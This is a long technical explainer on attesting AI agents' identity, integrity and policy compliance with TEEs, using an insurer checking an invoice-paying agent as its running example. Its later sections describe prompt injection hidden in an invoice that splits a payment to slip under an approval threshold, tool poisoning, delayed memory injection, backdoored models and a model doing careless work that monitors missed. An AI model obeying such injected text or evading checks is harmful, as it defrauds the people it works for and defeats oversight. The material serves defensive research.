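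Cocos AI, a system for running AI workloads in TEEs, had this weakness. According to CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-33697*, versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 tied the evidence to the instance's key but not to the TLS connection. Sardar and Dubeyko, two of the flaw's finders, reported it in October 2025, and it was added to the public vulnerability list in March 2026 with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. They and their co-authors modelled seven ways of binding evidence during the handshake, and report that ProVerif, an automated protocol checker, found relay attacks against all of them. One vendor, Privasys, abandoned the approach in September 2026.

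Sakurai takes a milder view. In a well-built design the attack needs a leaked private key, and Sakurai argues that only a physical attack would leak one, so proof that the machine is in a trustworthy data centre should be enough. This argument assumes that bugs in the agent's own software won't leak the key and that whoever runs the machine is not the attacker. An insurer checking up on the operator can't comfortably assume either.

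### Channel binding

The stronger answer is to tie the evidence to the particular connection, which is called channel binding. It uses the secret that both ends calculate in the handshake. Each end picks a private number and sends only the result of raising a public number *g* to that power, modulo a prime *p*. A toy version with *g* = 5 and *p* = 23 is far too small to be secure, but it shows why a relay fails:

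| Connection | Private numbers | Values sent | Shared secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer and altered server | 6 and 15 | 5⁶ mod 23 = 8 and 5¹⁵ mod 23 = 19 | 19⁶ mod 23 = 2 |
| Altered server and approved server | 15 and 4 | 5¹⁵ mod 23 = 19 and 5⁴ mod 23 = 4 | 19⁴ mod 23 = 3 |

The altered server can calculate both secrets, but they differ even though it used the same private number twice. With channel binding, the approved server derives a value from its own connection's secret and includes it in the evidence. That value comes from the secret 3, while the insurer expects one derived from the secret 2, so the check fails. The approved software must calculate the value itself, because if it accepted values from callers, the altered server could give it the one the insurer expects.

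*Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) proposes exchanging evidence after the handshake, when both ends already have the connection's secrets. An application might then send data before the check has finished, an objection Paul Wouters raised at a meeting of the responsible standards group, according to the minutes in IETF's *SEAT*. Gu and colleagues built TLSLatch, which holds back the client's outgoing traffic until verification succeeds. It ties the evidence to the value the server sends in the current handshake and works with existing applications unchanged. For small requests it took 57% to 66% less time than a design that wraps the connection in a second encrypted tunnel.

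No common protocol exists yet. As of September 2026, the IETF group had adopted only a document on goals and use cases, and none of the competing protocol drafts, according to *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*.

Even perfect channel binding covers only one connection. The company could let the insurer talk to the approved server while the altered one sends orders to the bank. To prevent this, the bank would have to check the evidence on the connection that carries the payment order, or accept only orders signed with an attested instance key.

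### Three proposals for agents

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system built on AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's H100 GPU. Omega's Trusted Agent Platform attests in two stages. When a user first connects, the platform puts the user's nonce, a hash of the GPU's report and a hash of a fresh public key into the processor's signed report. The user and the platform then use that public key to agree on an encryption key for later requests. When an agent finishes a task, the platform issues a smaller report that covers the agent's code, model and policy, together with the input, the result and a new nonce. It reuses measurements it has already made, which saves time.

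Of the three proposals, the one by Bodea and colleagues connects the most parts of an agent to hardware, and they implemented it. However, it mainly defends against the cloud provider and does not cover physical attacks. It also depends on a trusted registry for the agents and models it loads, and it does not try to establish which company is legally responsible.

*The Prove-Transform-Verify (PTV) Protocol for Attested Agent Identity* (Damodaran, 2026) describes a much less developed approach, which links an enrolled agent to a key in a TPM or similar hardware. The agent could then use a zero-knowledge proof to show, for example, that the hash of its configuration matches the enrolled value, without revealing the underlying data. A prototype took about 187 milliseconds to generate a proof and under 5 to check one, figures that Damodaran calls preliminary. The draft specifies message formats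 but leaves the choice of proof system open, and it expired in October 2026.

Damodaran says the protocol is meant to prove that an agent is running an authorised model, but acknowledges in the draft that it does not detect fine-tuning or replacement of the weights after enrolment. An insurer could take a valid result as evidence that the enrolled key holder answered, but would need separate evidence of which model was running.

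*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) relies on credentials and live tests instead of hardware. A controller registers the agent's decentralized identifier (DID) on a blockchain. An issuer confirms the controller through a trusted registry or a website with verified domain ownership, then tests the agent's model and tools before signing credentials about them. When two agents interact, one can request that the other complete a small task with its tools and send a signed hash of their conversation so far.

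Xu and colleagues implemented registration, authentication and the live tests on an Ethereum test network. With up to 50 pairs of agents at once, the whole exchange took about 13.5 seconds. The prototype's issuer fills in and signs a template, and the experiments did not measure how well an issuer could confirm an agent's model or controller. The prototype keeps the agent's keys in a local file, so anyone who copies that file and the conversation can answer as the agent, using any model good enough to complete the task.

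### Copies, moves and successors

Suppose the company also runs a refund agent with the same weights and runtime as the invoice agent, but a different system prompt. Otsuka and colleagues would call this one model and two agents. If the runtime loads the prompt after launch, both agents have the same launch measurement. Their instance keys differ, but that alone doesn't show which key belongs to which agent. The runtime has to hash the prompt and include the hash and the key in the evidence, and the issuer has to record which prompt belongs to which name.

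The same problem arises when two companies run identical copies of a commercial agent. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) found in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* that two attested TLS protocols sent attestation evidence instead of the usual certificate, which allowed an attacker to divert a client to a different server. The client could confirm what software the server was running but not whose server it was. Mihalcea and colleagues want protocols to support using attestation alongside an ordinary certificate, which lets the client check both.

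When the invoice agent moves to a new machine, it needs a new instance key if its old key was confined to the old TEE. It can keep its name, provided the issuer checks the new machine before giving it a credential. For moves between TEEs, Mihalcea and colleagues want the destination to attest that it can host the agent securely, and the source to attest that the agent has a legitimate origin. The issuer should also revoke the old instance's credential, because otherwise two copies could act under one name. AgentDID keeps the agent's key in a file, so copying that file is enough to move the agent or steal its identity.

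A fine-tuned successor has different weights, and therefore a different hash, but may do the same job under the same name. Hardware can't determine whether it is still the same agent, so the credential's issuer has to decide. An insurer may want the contract to require a new credential whenever the model changes. Omega makes some changes easier to trace because it measures the base model separately from LoRA adapters (small files that adjust a model). A verifier can then see that the company kept the base model and replaced the adapter.

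Several agents in one virtual machine share a device and a launch measurement, so the processor's report doesn't distinguish between them. Omega separates them with AMD's privilege levels. A small monitor runs at the highest level, the platform runs below it, and the agents run at the lowest level, where they cannot read the platform's memory. The platform also keeps the agents' memory separate from one another and measures each agent. An insurer that wants to know which agent ordered the 48,000-euro payment therefore relies on the platform's software as well as the chip.

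*When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of TEEs for agents, describes an alternative, which is to run each agent in its own TEE. The hardware then separates the agents, but Bodea and colleagues found that each confidential virtual machine took about 18 seconds to start, and they put the limit at roughly 500 per server.

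## Proving that the agent has not been altered

Once the insurer knows which agent ordered the 48,000-euro payment, it can ask whether that agent was still the one it had agreed to insure. In attestation, integrity means that the measured parts match their approved versions. Somebody approved a copy of each part and recorded its hash, and the hardware now reports the same hash. This does not measure quality. An agent that enforces a badly worded rule passes the check if the insurer approved the policy file containing it, and if the company then corrects the wording, the agent fails until somebody approves the new file.

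### The parts and who vouches for them

An agent has no single hash. Its parts change at different rates, and different organisations know what the correct version looks like.

| Part | Hash at start-up? | Legitimate changes | Source of the reference value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware and operating system | Yes, during boot | With each security patch, often monthly | The hardware makers and the operating system's publisher |
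| Agent runtime and guardrail | Yes | With each release, perhaps every few weeks | The publisher, or an outside reviewer if the company wrote its own |
| Model weights | Yes, if the company runs the model itself | When the company changes or fine-tunes the model | The model's publisher, or whoever tested the fine-tuned version |
| System prompt and policy file | Yes | Whenever the company edits its instructions | An outside reviewer, since the company writes both |
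| Tool definitions | Yes, if the company keeps fixed copies | When a tool's provider updates them | The provider, once somebody has reviewed the text |
| Memory | Yes, but with nothing to compare it to | With every invoice | Nobody |
| Retrieved content | No, it arrives later | With every task | Nobody |

Firmware and operating systems are updated so often that the insurer's verifier needs a list of acceptable versions. The company may also point out that its servers use secure boot, in which a machine starts only software signed by the manufacturer. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) distinguishes this from remote attestation. Secure boot needs only a public key that nobody can overwrite, whereas attestation needs a private key in the chip to sign a report. Secure boot alone protects the machine but produces no evidence that the insurer can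 check.

Model weights usually come as several large files. The publisher can hash each file, list the hashes, and hash the list, which gives one value for the whole model. At a reading speed of 2 gigabytes per second, hashing a 500-gigabyte model takes 250 seconds, so a server would do it when it loads the model and not before each payment. If the server's value differs from the publisher's, a verifier can tell that the model has changed but not how. A compressed copy that gives almost the same answers fails to match, and so does a copy with a hidden backdoor.

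The system prompt is short and easy to hash, but many runtimes build it from a template and add the date or the user's name, so the hash of the finished text keeps changing. A verifier can instead check the template's hash and rely on the runtime's measurement to cover the code that fills it in.

A tool definition is the text that tells the model what a tool does and which inputs it takes. Agents often fetch these definitions from other people's servers over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The server's owner can change the text at any time and insert harmful instructions that the model will read, which is known as tool poisoning. In *Securing the Agentic Future*, the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, summarizes its advice to the US and British governments. The paper warns that MCP makes authentication optional and that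 the rules for signing packages are inconsistent. The invoice company can keep an approved copy of each definition and have the measured runtime refuse any other, but the bank could still change what its server does without changing the definition.

There is no approved copy of the agent's memory to compare it with, so hardware can instead attest to the program that writes to memory, including its rules. For example, a rule might allow only the accounting system to change a supplier's bank details.

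### Agents that rent their model

Many agents call a hosted model through an API, the interface a provider offers to other companies' software. Suppose the invoice agent does this. The company's server can attest that it is running the approved runtime, which contains the provider's address and checks the provider's certificate. The insurer can then conclude that the agent sent its request to a server with a valid certificate for that address, and that the request named a certain model.

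The company's hardware can't show which weights produced a reply. The reply usually includes a model name, but the provider's software supplies it. Some names refer to the newest version, so the provider may legitimately replace the weights without changing the name. Ruiloba Portilla lists silent substitution among the main reasons for wanting hardware verification. A provider could serve a cheaper model or edit its own system prompt, and customers couldn't reliably tell. They also have no proof that the model they are using is the one that underwent safety evaluations. Testing the model's answers catches crude substitutions but often misses subtle ones.

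To close this gap, the provider would have to run the model in its own TEE, with software that hashes the weights, and send the evidence to the agent. The agent's runtime could check that evidence and include a hash of it in its own report. The insurer would still need a reference value for weights it will never see. The provider could publish the hash of the weights, and a testing organisation could state that it evaluated the model whose weights have that hash. Even without such a statement, an unchanged hash would show that the model hadn't changed since the insurer ran its own tests.

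Some providers of private AI services have not got this far. Google launched Private AI Compute, which runs its Gemini models for private requests, in November 2025. At launch, Google relied on an outside auditor's review of the design and still planned to add further attestation that outsiders could check.

### From source code to an approved hash

People review source code, but the hardware measures the binary, the machine-readable program that a compiler makes from the source. Even if the insurer's expert reads the runtime's source code and finds the approval check in order, the binary on the server may not contain that check.

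With a reproducible build, the same source code and build tools always produce the same binary, bit for bit, so the expert can compile the source, hash the result, and compare it with the measurement in the attestation report. Ordinary builds often produce a different hash for trivial reasons, such as a date that the compiler writes into the file. *They don't care about this* (2026) examined 115 projects that use TEEs, interviewed 12 developers who work with Intel's SGX, and found that reproducible builds were the exception. For most such software, then, an outside verifier can confirm that a known binary is running, but not which source code it came from.

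A publisher that wants to keep its source code secret could use an attestable build, an idea from Hugenroth and colleagues that *Attestable Audit* (2026) adopts. A builder program runs in a TEE, takes the private source code S and the build configuration C, and produces the binary B. The hardware then signs a report that contains

H( H(S), H(C), m(B) )

Here H is a hash function and m(B) is the measurement the binary will have when it runs. The publisher releases the three inner values but keeps the source code and the binary private. An auditor who has read the source under a confidentiality agreement can hash it, find the same hash in the report, and learn which measurement to expect from the company's server. Outsiders must be able to inspect the builder, so its developers have to publish either its binaries or source code that compiles reproducibly.

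The auditor should also ask to see the configuration, because a build setting could leave out the approval check. The report proves only that this source code and some configuration with the stated hash produced the binary.

The publisher might also make a special build for one customer and sign it like any other. A public release log makes this hard to hide. The publisher adds the measurement of each approved release to a list that allows additions but no deletions, and verifiers accept only measurements on the list. The publisher can still make the special build, but must list it where researchers and other customers can see it. The invoice company could log the hash of its system prompt in the same way, which would show when the prompt changed without revealing the text.

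### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple uses a public log of software releases for Private Cloud Compute, the service that handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* described the design in 2024. The user's device is both verifier and relying party. It compares each server's attested measurements with the log and encrypts the request only to servers whose measurements match a listed release. The servers cannot load additional code while they run, and administrators have no remote login. The model files have the same integrity protection as the code.

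Apple also publishes the software itself, but it can wait up to 90 days after adding a release to the log, so devices may trust a release for that long before researchers can examine it.

In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the servers there combine Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip.

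Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the fleet, meant to make it harder to add a tampered machine unnoticed. For components that could leak user data, attestation depends on at least two independent vendors. Google Cloud says the two companies built open-source host software so that outsiders can inspect it. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer. Although the hardware evidence no longer depends on one company, the reference values still do, because Apple's devices accept only software that Apple has approved.

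PCC gives users a hosted model that its provider attests, which is what the invoice company's insurer would like. But *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) reports that PCC has no interface for other companies' software, that Apple publishes only part of the source code, and that outsiders cannot reproduce the builds.

Each request contains a token that proves the device may use the service, and the published source code checks the token's signature. When the researchers overwrote the signature with zeros, the live service still answered. This did not give outsiders free access, because a request also needs a second, valid token. But anyone relying on the published code would have wrongly believed that the servers rejected tokens with invalid signatures.

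In November, *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) still listed the lack of reproducible builds as a limitation. It also argues that reproducible builds would not prove that Apple's servers never learn from user data. Approved software has legitimate access to each request and could compute a training update from it. A reviewer would have to examine the weights, configuration, tool calls and whatever the system stores, as well as the code.

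Approved software can also contain mistakes. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a flaw in Apple's own code for setting up PCC's servers. The flaw compromised PCC's privacy and security guarantees, and Apple paid the finder $150,000. Apple also commissions outside audits of how it sets up and checks the servers, and publishes a report every quarter, but the auditor gives no assurance about the AI services themselves.

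### Hash checks inside one process

Some systems compare hashes without special hardware. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, a monitor written in Python runs just before the agent's model and compares the model, a web search tool and a hash of the system prompt with values recorded at set-up. In trials, the monitor stopped every swapped-in model and every altered system prompt. Without it, 27% of altered prompts were stopped, but no swapped-in models were, because the substitute, GPT-3.5-Turbo, carried out the task.

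The monitor runs in the same process as the agent, so its checks are not remote attestation. The paper describes them as "not signed reports". Anyone who controls the process can alter the monitor along with the agent. An altered monitor could hash the approved prompt, give the model a different one, and report a match. The isolation that RFC 9334 requires is meant to prevent this. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains that even the owner of a TEE cannot forge its report.

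The released version of ATI sends signed reports to other organisations, but the agent's host generates them. According to the paper, the system can't detect false reports from a compromised host. In the invoice case, the host belongs to the company that the insurer is checking. A TPM or TEE could address this, but the prototype uses neither.

The monitor's comparisons are also fairly shallow. It identifies the tool by its module and function name, so it would presumably miss an edit inside a function that kept its name. OpenAI has not released the weights of GPT-4o-mini, one of the tested models, so the monitor can't have hashed them. It could detect that a company had switched its agent to a different model, but not that a provider had changed the weights under the same model name. Such checks may be enough for a company that wants to catch its own mistakes.

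### Between the measurement and the payment

A fresh quote can rest on an old measurement, so somebody could change a file between the hashing and the payment without the quote revealing it. ATI's simulation has a similar gap, because the monitor checks the first agent that a request reaches but not the agents that the first one then contacts.

Measuring the agent repeatedly leaves less time for an unnoticed change. Suppose somebody swaps the policy file for 90 seconds to let a payment through, and measured software hashes the file once every ten minutes. The person can avoid the check if it runs at predictable times. If it runs at a random moment in each ten-minute period, it has about a 15% chance (90/600) of catching the swap. A check every 60 seconds would always catch a 90-second swap, but could miss a 30-second one.

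A better method is to measure the copy that the program uses. The guardrail reads the policy file into protected memory, hashes that copy, applies the same copy to the payment, and reports the hash with its decision. Later changes to the file on disk have no effect on this payment. A model is too large to hash each time, but the system can divide the model's files into small blocks, arrange the blocks' hashes in a tree with a single value at the top, and check each block as it is read.

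Hashing files again won't reveal every change. An attacker who exploits a bug can alter the running program in memory while the file on disk stays the same, and may also take over the measuring software. Ruiloba Portilla describes a dynamic root of trust, which lets a machine start a new chain of measurements without restarting. This gives the verifier a clean starting point for what runs next, but doesn't show what ran before the new chain began.

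### Instructions hidden in an invoice

Suppose a supplier's 48,000-euro invoice contains a small-print instruction for the agent to pay in five instalments of 9,600 euros. The agent reads the invoice, as it is supposed to, and follows the instruction. Each payment is below the 10,000-euro threshold, so the guardrail allows all five without human approval. The firmware, runtime, weights, system prompt and policy file match their reference values throughout.

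Prompt injection, in which text that the agent reads as data works as an instruction, changes the agent's behaviour without changing any measured part, so re-measurement doesn't detect it. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* tested this with an instruction hidden in a student's advising notes. The attacks failed 51% of the time without any defences and 52% of the time with all of them. They always succeeded on two of the five models but failed 93% of the time on another. The models the paper names, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, are now old, and current ones may do better, though not because of the hash checks.

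Persistent memory can delay the effect of an indirect prompt injection. Kurtz and Krawiecka list it, along with documents and emails, among the routes for such attacks. An agent could save a false note about a supplier's bank account from an invoice it reads in March, then act on the note in June. The Confidential Computing Consortium warns that such a delay makes detection very difficult.

Attestation can still limit the damage, because injected text can't switch off a guardrail that runs outside the model, and the hardware can report that the approved guardrail was loaded. ATI also enforces fixed rules whenever an agent calls a tool. These rules stopped 75% of repeated transactions, up from 15%, and 71% of forbidden changes to another organisation's records, up from 16%. They missed the rest partly because a rule applies only to calls that match it. Some models, for example, left out the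 transaction number that one rule relied on. Similarly, a limit per payment misses five instalments of 9,600 euros that a limit per invoice would catch. The insurer can look for such gaps in the policy file before it approves the hash.

### An unaltered model that behaves badly

A model can also misbehave without any hidden instruction, because of something it learned in training. Ruiloba Portilla warns that attackers can plant backdoors at that stage, for example by poisoning the training data. A backdoored model behaves normally until it meets a trigger, such as a particular supplier's name. If the attacker planted the backdoor before the model's approval, the hash still matches because the approved weights already contain the backdoor.

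Nobody had tampered with the model. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts, although OpenAI did not find the exact cause. A hash of the model's weights would have been the same however the researchers described the task. OpenAI's monitors, which checked behaviour, also mostly missed the problem. An invoice agent might do careless work for one kind of supplier while every measurement still matched its expected value.

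The hash of the weights is useful mainly because it links the running model to earlier tests. If the insurer's testers found that a model approved 2% of fraudulent invoices, a matching hash shows that the same model is now in use, though the rate could change with different invoices or a different system prompt. The running model also has any fault the testers missed, but once someone discovers it, the insurer can use the recorded hashes to find every policyholder running the affected weights.

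## Turning a compliance requirement into something hardware can sign

An insurer that knows which agent it is dealing with, and that nobody has altered it, still needs to know whether the agent complies with the contract. A processor can't sign that conclusion. It can sign only hashes and short pieces of data that measured software supplies, and somebody must then compare those facts with the requirement to decide whether the agent complies. Signed facts and judgments of compliance are easy to confuse. RAND, for example, defines attestation as technical assurance about a system's properties, but then describes it as paperwork for annual model reviews and regulatory reports. Kurtz and Krawiecka point out that knowing an agent runs on verified hardware is not enough to govern it.

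Four kinds of signed fact can support a conclusion about compliance.

| Signed fact | What establishes it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The server loaded a policy file with this hash | Measured software that hashes the file | Whether the file expresses the requirement |
| A guardrail ran on this output | A measured program that carries the agent's traffic | Whether the guardrail judged correctly |
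| This model got this score on this test | A measured test program | Whether the test resembles the agent's work |
| The agent's observed actions stayed within these limits | A monitor that records what the agent does | Whether the limits are right and the monitor saw everything |

### Writing the approval rule as a policy

The insurance contract requires a person's approval for any payment above 10,000 euros. A guardrail needs something more exact, such as this:

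1. If the invoice total is 10,000 euros or less, including tax, allow the payment.
2. Otherwise, look for a signed approval that names the same invoice, bank account and amount.
3. If a key on the list of approvers signed it within the past 24 hours, allow the payment.
4. In every other case, block the payment.

Whoever drafts the file decides several points that the contract left open. The contract doesn't specify whether the invoice amount includes tax, so an invoice for 9,000 euros plus 20% tax could count as either 9,000 or 10,800 euros. It also doesn't specify how long an approval lasts, or whether the employee who entered an invoice may also approve it. The version above would let that employee approve it if their key is on the list.

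The rule always gives the same answer for the same inputs. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes using this property to check agents' actions one at a time. Outside sources sign the facts that a decision needs, and a program applies a written policy to them. A third party can later check the signatures and run the policy again. For the 48,000-euro payment, the insurer would need the policy file, the payment request and the manager's signed approval. If the insurer runs the rule and gets "block", the approved guardrail can't have given "allow" for those inputs.

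The proposal also covers facts that require a calculation, such as a drug dosage. The agent runs approved code and submits evidence, for example from a TEE, that this code produced the figure. Each successful action yields a signed receipt, which the policy for a later action can require. For example, an invoice policy could require a receipt for a delivery check before any payment.

Under such a rule, the invoice server's hardware would sign a report at the start of the session containing the guardrail's measurement and the policy file's hash. Then, for each payment, the guardrail would hash the request, the approval and its decision, and the processor would sign that hash.

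### The server loaded this policy file

The hash of a policy file is the simplest of these facts to attest, and Microsoft already uses the method in a commercial cloud service. *Parma* (Johnson, Volos and colleagues, 2023) describes the design. Cloud customers often ship their software in containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run. The cloud provider's software decides which containers start, in what order and with which commands. It keeps this control even when the virtual machine runs in a TEE, so a compromised host could still start a malicious container inside the protected area.

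Parma uses an execution policy in which the customer lists every permitted action. A program inside the virtual machine, the guest agent, refuses anything else. When the host sends a request to add a piece of a container, for example, the guest agent compares that piece's hash with the hashes in the policy. The host puts the policy's own hash in a 256-bit field of the AMD SEV-SNP report at launch, and nobody can change it afterwards. However, running software can put a new value in the 64-byte field for the caller's data each time it requests a report.

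Johnson and colleagues describe the result as an inductive proof about the machine's future. If the machine starts in an approved state and the guest agent permits only the steps on the list, the policy allows every later state too. The argument assumes that the guest agent has no bugs. On a standard set of processor tests, the mean overhead was 13% compared with running outside the TEE. The execution policies themselves added less than 1%.

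A Parma policy controls which programs start, not which payments go out, but the invoice company could still use one to specify the exact container that holds its guardrail and approval rule. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* describes a mistake that this would expose. If a developer installs Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which checks agents' tool calls against rules, but forgets to load a policy, the toolkit allows every action while its dashboard still shows the agent as "governed". An insurer that expected a particular policy hash would notice that it was missing. The measured files would also have to include the setting that decides whether the toolkit allows or blocks actions by default.

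### A guardrail ran on this output

A server can load a guardrail and still send some outputs without running them through it. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer who advertises a well-known open-source guardrail but skips it or runs an altered copy. The agent's users can't tell that this has happened, and they can't inspect the agent because its prompts are the developer's trade secret.

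The proposed solution is a public wrapper program that contains the guardrail and carries all traffic to and from the agent. The TEE measures the wrapper at launch. The developer then loads the private agent, which the measurement does not cover. For each request, the wrapper obtains a signed attestation document that includes its own measurement and this value:

d = Hash(input, response)

A user checks the signature and the measurement as usual, then hashes the input and response and checks that the result equals d. If everything matches, this wrapper received this input and released this response. Because the public code sends every response through the guardrail, the user can conclude that the guardrail ran.

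Jin and colleagues simulated three kinds of tampering, and the checks detected all of them.

| Tampering | What gave it away | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a line of the guardrail's code | Wrong measurement | 10 of 10 |
| Changing a byte of the attestation document | Invalid signature | 100 of 100 |
| Changing the response | Wrong hash | 100 of 100 |

These results show that the prototype works as designed, but any sound use of hashes and signatures should pass such tests. The harder attacks leave the measurement, signature and hash intact.

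The prototype ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an AWS Nitro Enclave, with GPT-5.1 as the model. Generating responses and running the guardrails took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary server. Each attestation added about 100 milliseconds, and a user could check one in about 5 milliseconds. The server cost 18.5 times as much, at 19.2 cents an hour instead of 1.04 cents, mainly because the enclave must hold all of its software in memory and so needs a larger machine. That comes to about $140 a month, a small expense for a company that pays 48,000-euro invoices.

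The guardrail's accuracy is a bigger problem. One of the two guardrails in the experiments was Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. On unsafe content, 59% of its alarms were correct (its precision) and it caught 54% of the unsafe items (its recall). The F1 score combines the two figures:

F1 = 2 × 0.59 × 0.54 / (0.59 + 0.54) ≈ 0.56

A perfect guardrail would score 1, but this one would let through 46 out of 100 unsafe items, each with a valid proof that the guardrail had run. The other guardrail, a fact-checking program, did better, with an F1 of 0.76 on false statements.

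A malicious developer can lower these figures further. Because the guardrail is public, the developer can practise on a private copy until harmful responses get past it. The unmeasured agent might also exploit a flaw in the wrapper to run its own commands inside the TEE. Jin and colleagues suggest restricting the agent to prompts and other non-executable files. They also warn developers not to advertise proof of guardrail as proof of safety.

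In the experiment, the server's hardware also could not attest the model that gave the verdict, because the wrapper reached Llama Guard through OpenRouter, an outside service that gives access to hosted models. The same limit applies to any rented model. Jin and colleagues leave it to the verifier to decide whether to trust such services.

The invoice company can avoid much of this, because its guardrail is a few lines of fixed logic that a reviewer can read in full. Microsoft reports that its toolkit evaluates a rule like this in under 0.1 milliseconds. But, as with attested connections, the proofs protect the insurer only if the bank rejects payment orders that lack a proof.

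### This model got this score on this test

Some requirements concern performance, such as a minimum rate of catching fraudulent invoices. For these, hardware can attest that a test took place and what the result was. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, built an early system for this. Model providers often publish model cards, short documents that list a model's intended uses and test results, and readers have to trust that the results are real. In Laminator, a test program runs in an Intel SGX TEE. It loads the model M and the test set D, calculates the share of correct answers, and produces

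Sign(H(M), H(D), accuracy)

As with any measured program, someone must first confirm that this one really calculates accuracy. Similar programs attest which data the provider used to train a model, or the proportion of men and women in a data set.

The test models were small, with at most 14.7 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Attesting their accuracy added no more than 0.35% to the running time, but attesting a single answer added between 40% and 3,955%. In the most extreme case, the model's work took less than a millisecond and the attestation took 29 milliseconds. The TEE could instead attest a signing key once and then sign each answer in software in less than 5 milliseconds.

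Duddu and colleagues write that attestation "guarantees the computations done, not their correctness". For example, a provider can attest that it trained a model with a privacy-protecting method even if the method contains a bug. The signature also doesn't show whether the test set was suitable, so their Laminator system relies on outside organisations to certify that.

In Laminator, the provider holds the test data and could train the model on it beforehand. The provider also usually doesn't want to give an auditor the model's weights. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure in which neither side sees the other's material.

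1. The auditor and the provider each check the attestation report of a newly started TEE. The auditor then encrypts the test program and questions for it, and the provider encrypts the model.
2. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area that prevents the model and the test program from interfering with anything else.
3. It signs the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions together with the score, and publishes the result in a public log.
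4. When a customer later uses the model, a TEE checks that the model's hash matches the one in the log. It then signs the customer's prompt, the answer and the score together.

An insurer would benefit most from the last step, which links a test score to the model that handled a particular invoice.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B on AWS Nitro Enclaves without a GPU, with 500 prompts for each of three tests. It ran at 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) per second, compared with 202 on a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues report that it cost 21.7 times as much as using a GPU, but that ratio seems to be for an ordinary server without a trusted execution environment (TEE), which cost $2.61 per 100,000 tokens against $0.12 for the GPU. The TEE version cost $5.80, about 48 times as much as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a GPU with its own TEE could reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

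The model also had to be compressed to fit in limited memory. The compressed version scored 51.4% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, while the uncompressed version scored 58.9% on the GPU. A TEE can attest that the compressed model came from the original, but their scores aren't interchangeable, so an insurer has to check that the hash next to the score belongs to the version that handles its client's invoices.

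Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, combine Intel TDX with an NVIDIA H100 GPU, which makes attested tests of language models much faster. Their main difficulty was large data sets. Some exceed 800 gigabytes, which is too much for protected memory, so the software reads records from an ordinary disk in random order. To leave no time for anyone to replace a record, the system hashes each one as it reads it, and multiplies the hashes together modulo a large prime number:

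total = h(record₁ || 1) × h(record₂ || 2) × … mod p

Multiplying numbers in any order gives the same product. As a toy example, suppose p is 101 and three records have the hashes 7, 12 and 30. Their product is 2,520, which leaves a remainder of 96 when divided by 101. If someone alters the second record and its hash becomes 13, the product is 2,730, which leaves a remainder of 3. Each hash also covers the record's position number, so the owner can't supply record 5 when the software requests record 2.

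Testing Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU took 7.9 minutes instead of 7.7 with the questions in protected memory, and 8.8 instead of 7.8 when the software read them from disk. Attesting a single set of answers to separate questions took 43.3 seconds instead of 14.5, mostly because the software had to hash the model. That fixed overhead mattered less in a simulated chat session with 50 prompts, where the time rose from 227 to 256 seconds. Chantasantitam and colleagues also verified the protocol with an automated prover, though they exclude physical attacks on the hardware.

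Suppose the insurer's auditor tests the invoice agent's model on 1,000 old invoices, 50 of them fraudulent, and the model flags 48 of the 50. Hardware can sign the hashes along with the figure of 96%. But if the company chooses the test, it can run ten different tests and show the insurer only the best result, which will carry a genuine signature. The insurer can prevent this by choosing the test in advance.

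### The agent's actions stayed within these limits

A test covers only what the agent did during the test, but a monitor can check the agent's actions against a list of limits while the agent works. Li, Niu and colleagues built such a monitor, AEGIS, for supercomputers that many research groups share (*Attestation is All You Need*, 2026). It is meant to stop an agent that has valid credentials but follows an attacker's instructions, for example after a prompt injection.

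Each agent gets a profile, suited to its task, that sets which files the agent may read, which network addresses it may contact, which tools it may start, how much data it may send and whether it may share data with other agents. A user can write the profile, start from a template, or have a language model draft it from the task description. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job's number so an attacker can't substitute a more permissive one.

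While the agent runs, a collector in the operating system records the files it opens, its network connections and the programs it starts. Every second, the collector signs a bundle of this evidence and sends it to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile. For minor violations, AEGIS slows the agent down. For more serious ones, it withdraws file access, suspends the job, or ends it and cancels the agent's credentials.

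Li and colleagues staged four attacks, three times each. They hid instructions in a data file, left instructions in a folder that several users shared, compromised one of the agent's tools, and had several agents smuggle data out together. AEGIS detected every attack, typically after half a second, by which time the agent had sent out between 50 and 519 bytes. The delay depends mainly on how often the collector reports, and it rose to five seconds when reports came every ten seconds. In a separate controlled comparison, each of four simpler defences caught at most two of the attacks. AEGIS raised no false alarms in six harmless workflows, but these contained only 42 actions. The researchers had also designed the attacks themselves.

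The profile matters more than the monitoring, because an action is a violation only if the profile restricts it. When Li and colleagues reduced the policy to limits on file paths, AEGIS detected none of the four attacks in the controlled tests. They name this dependence on the profile as the main limitation of the approach.

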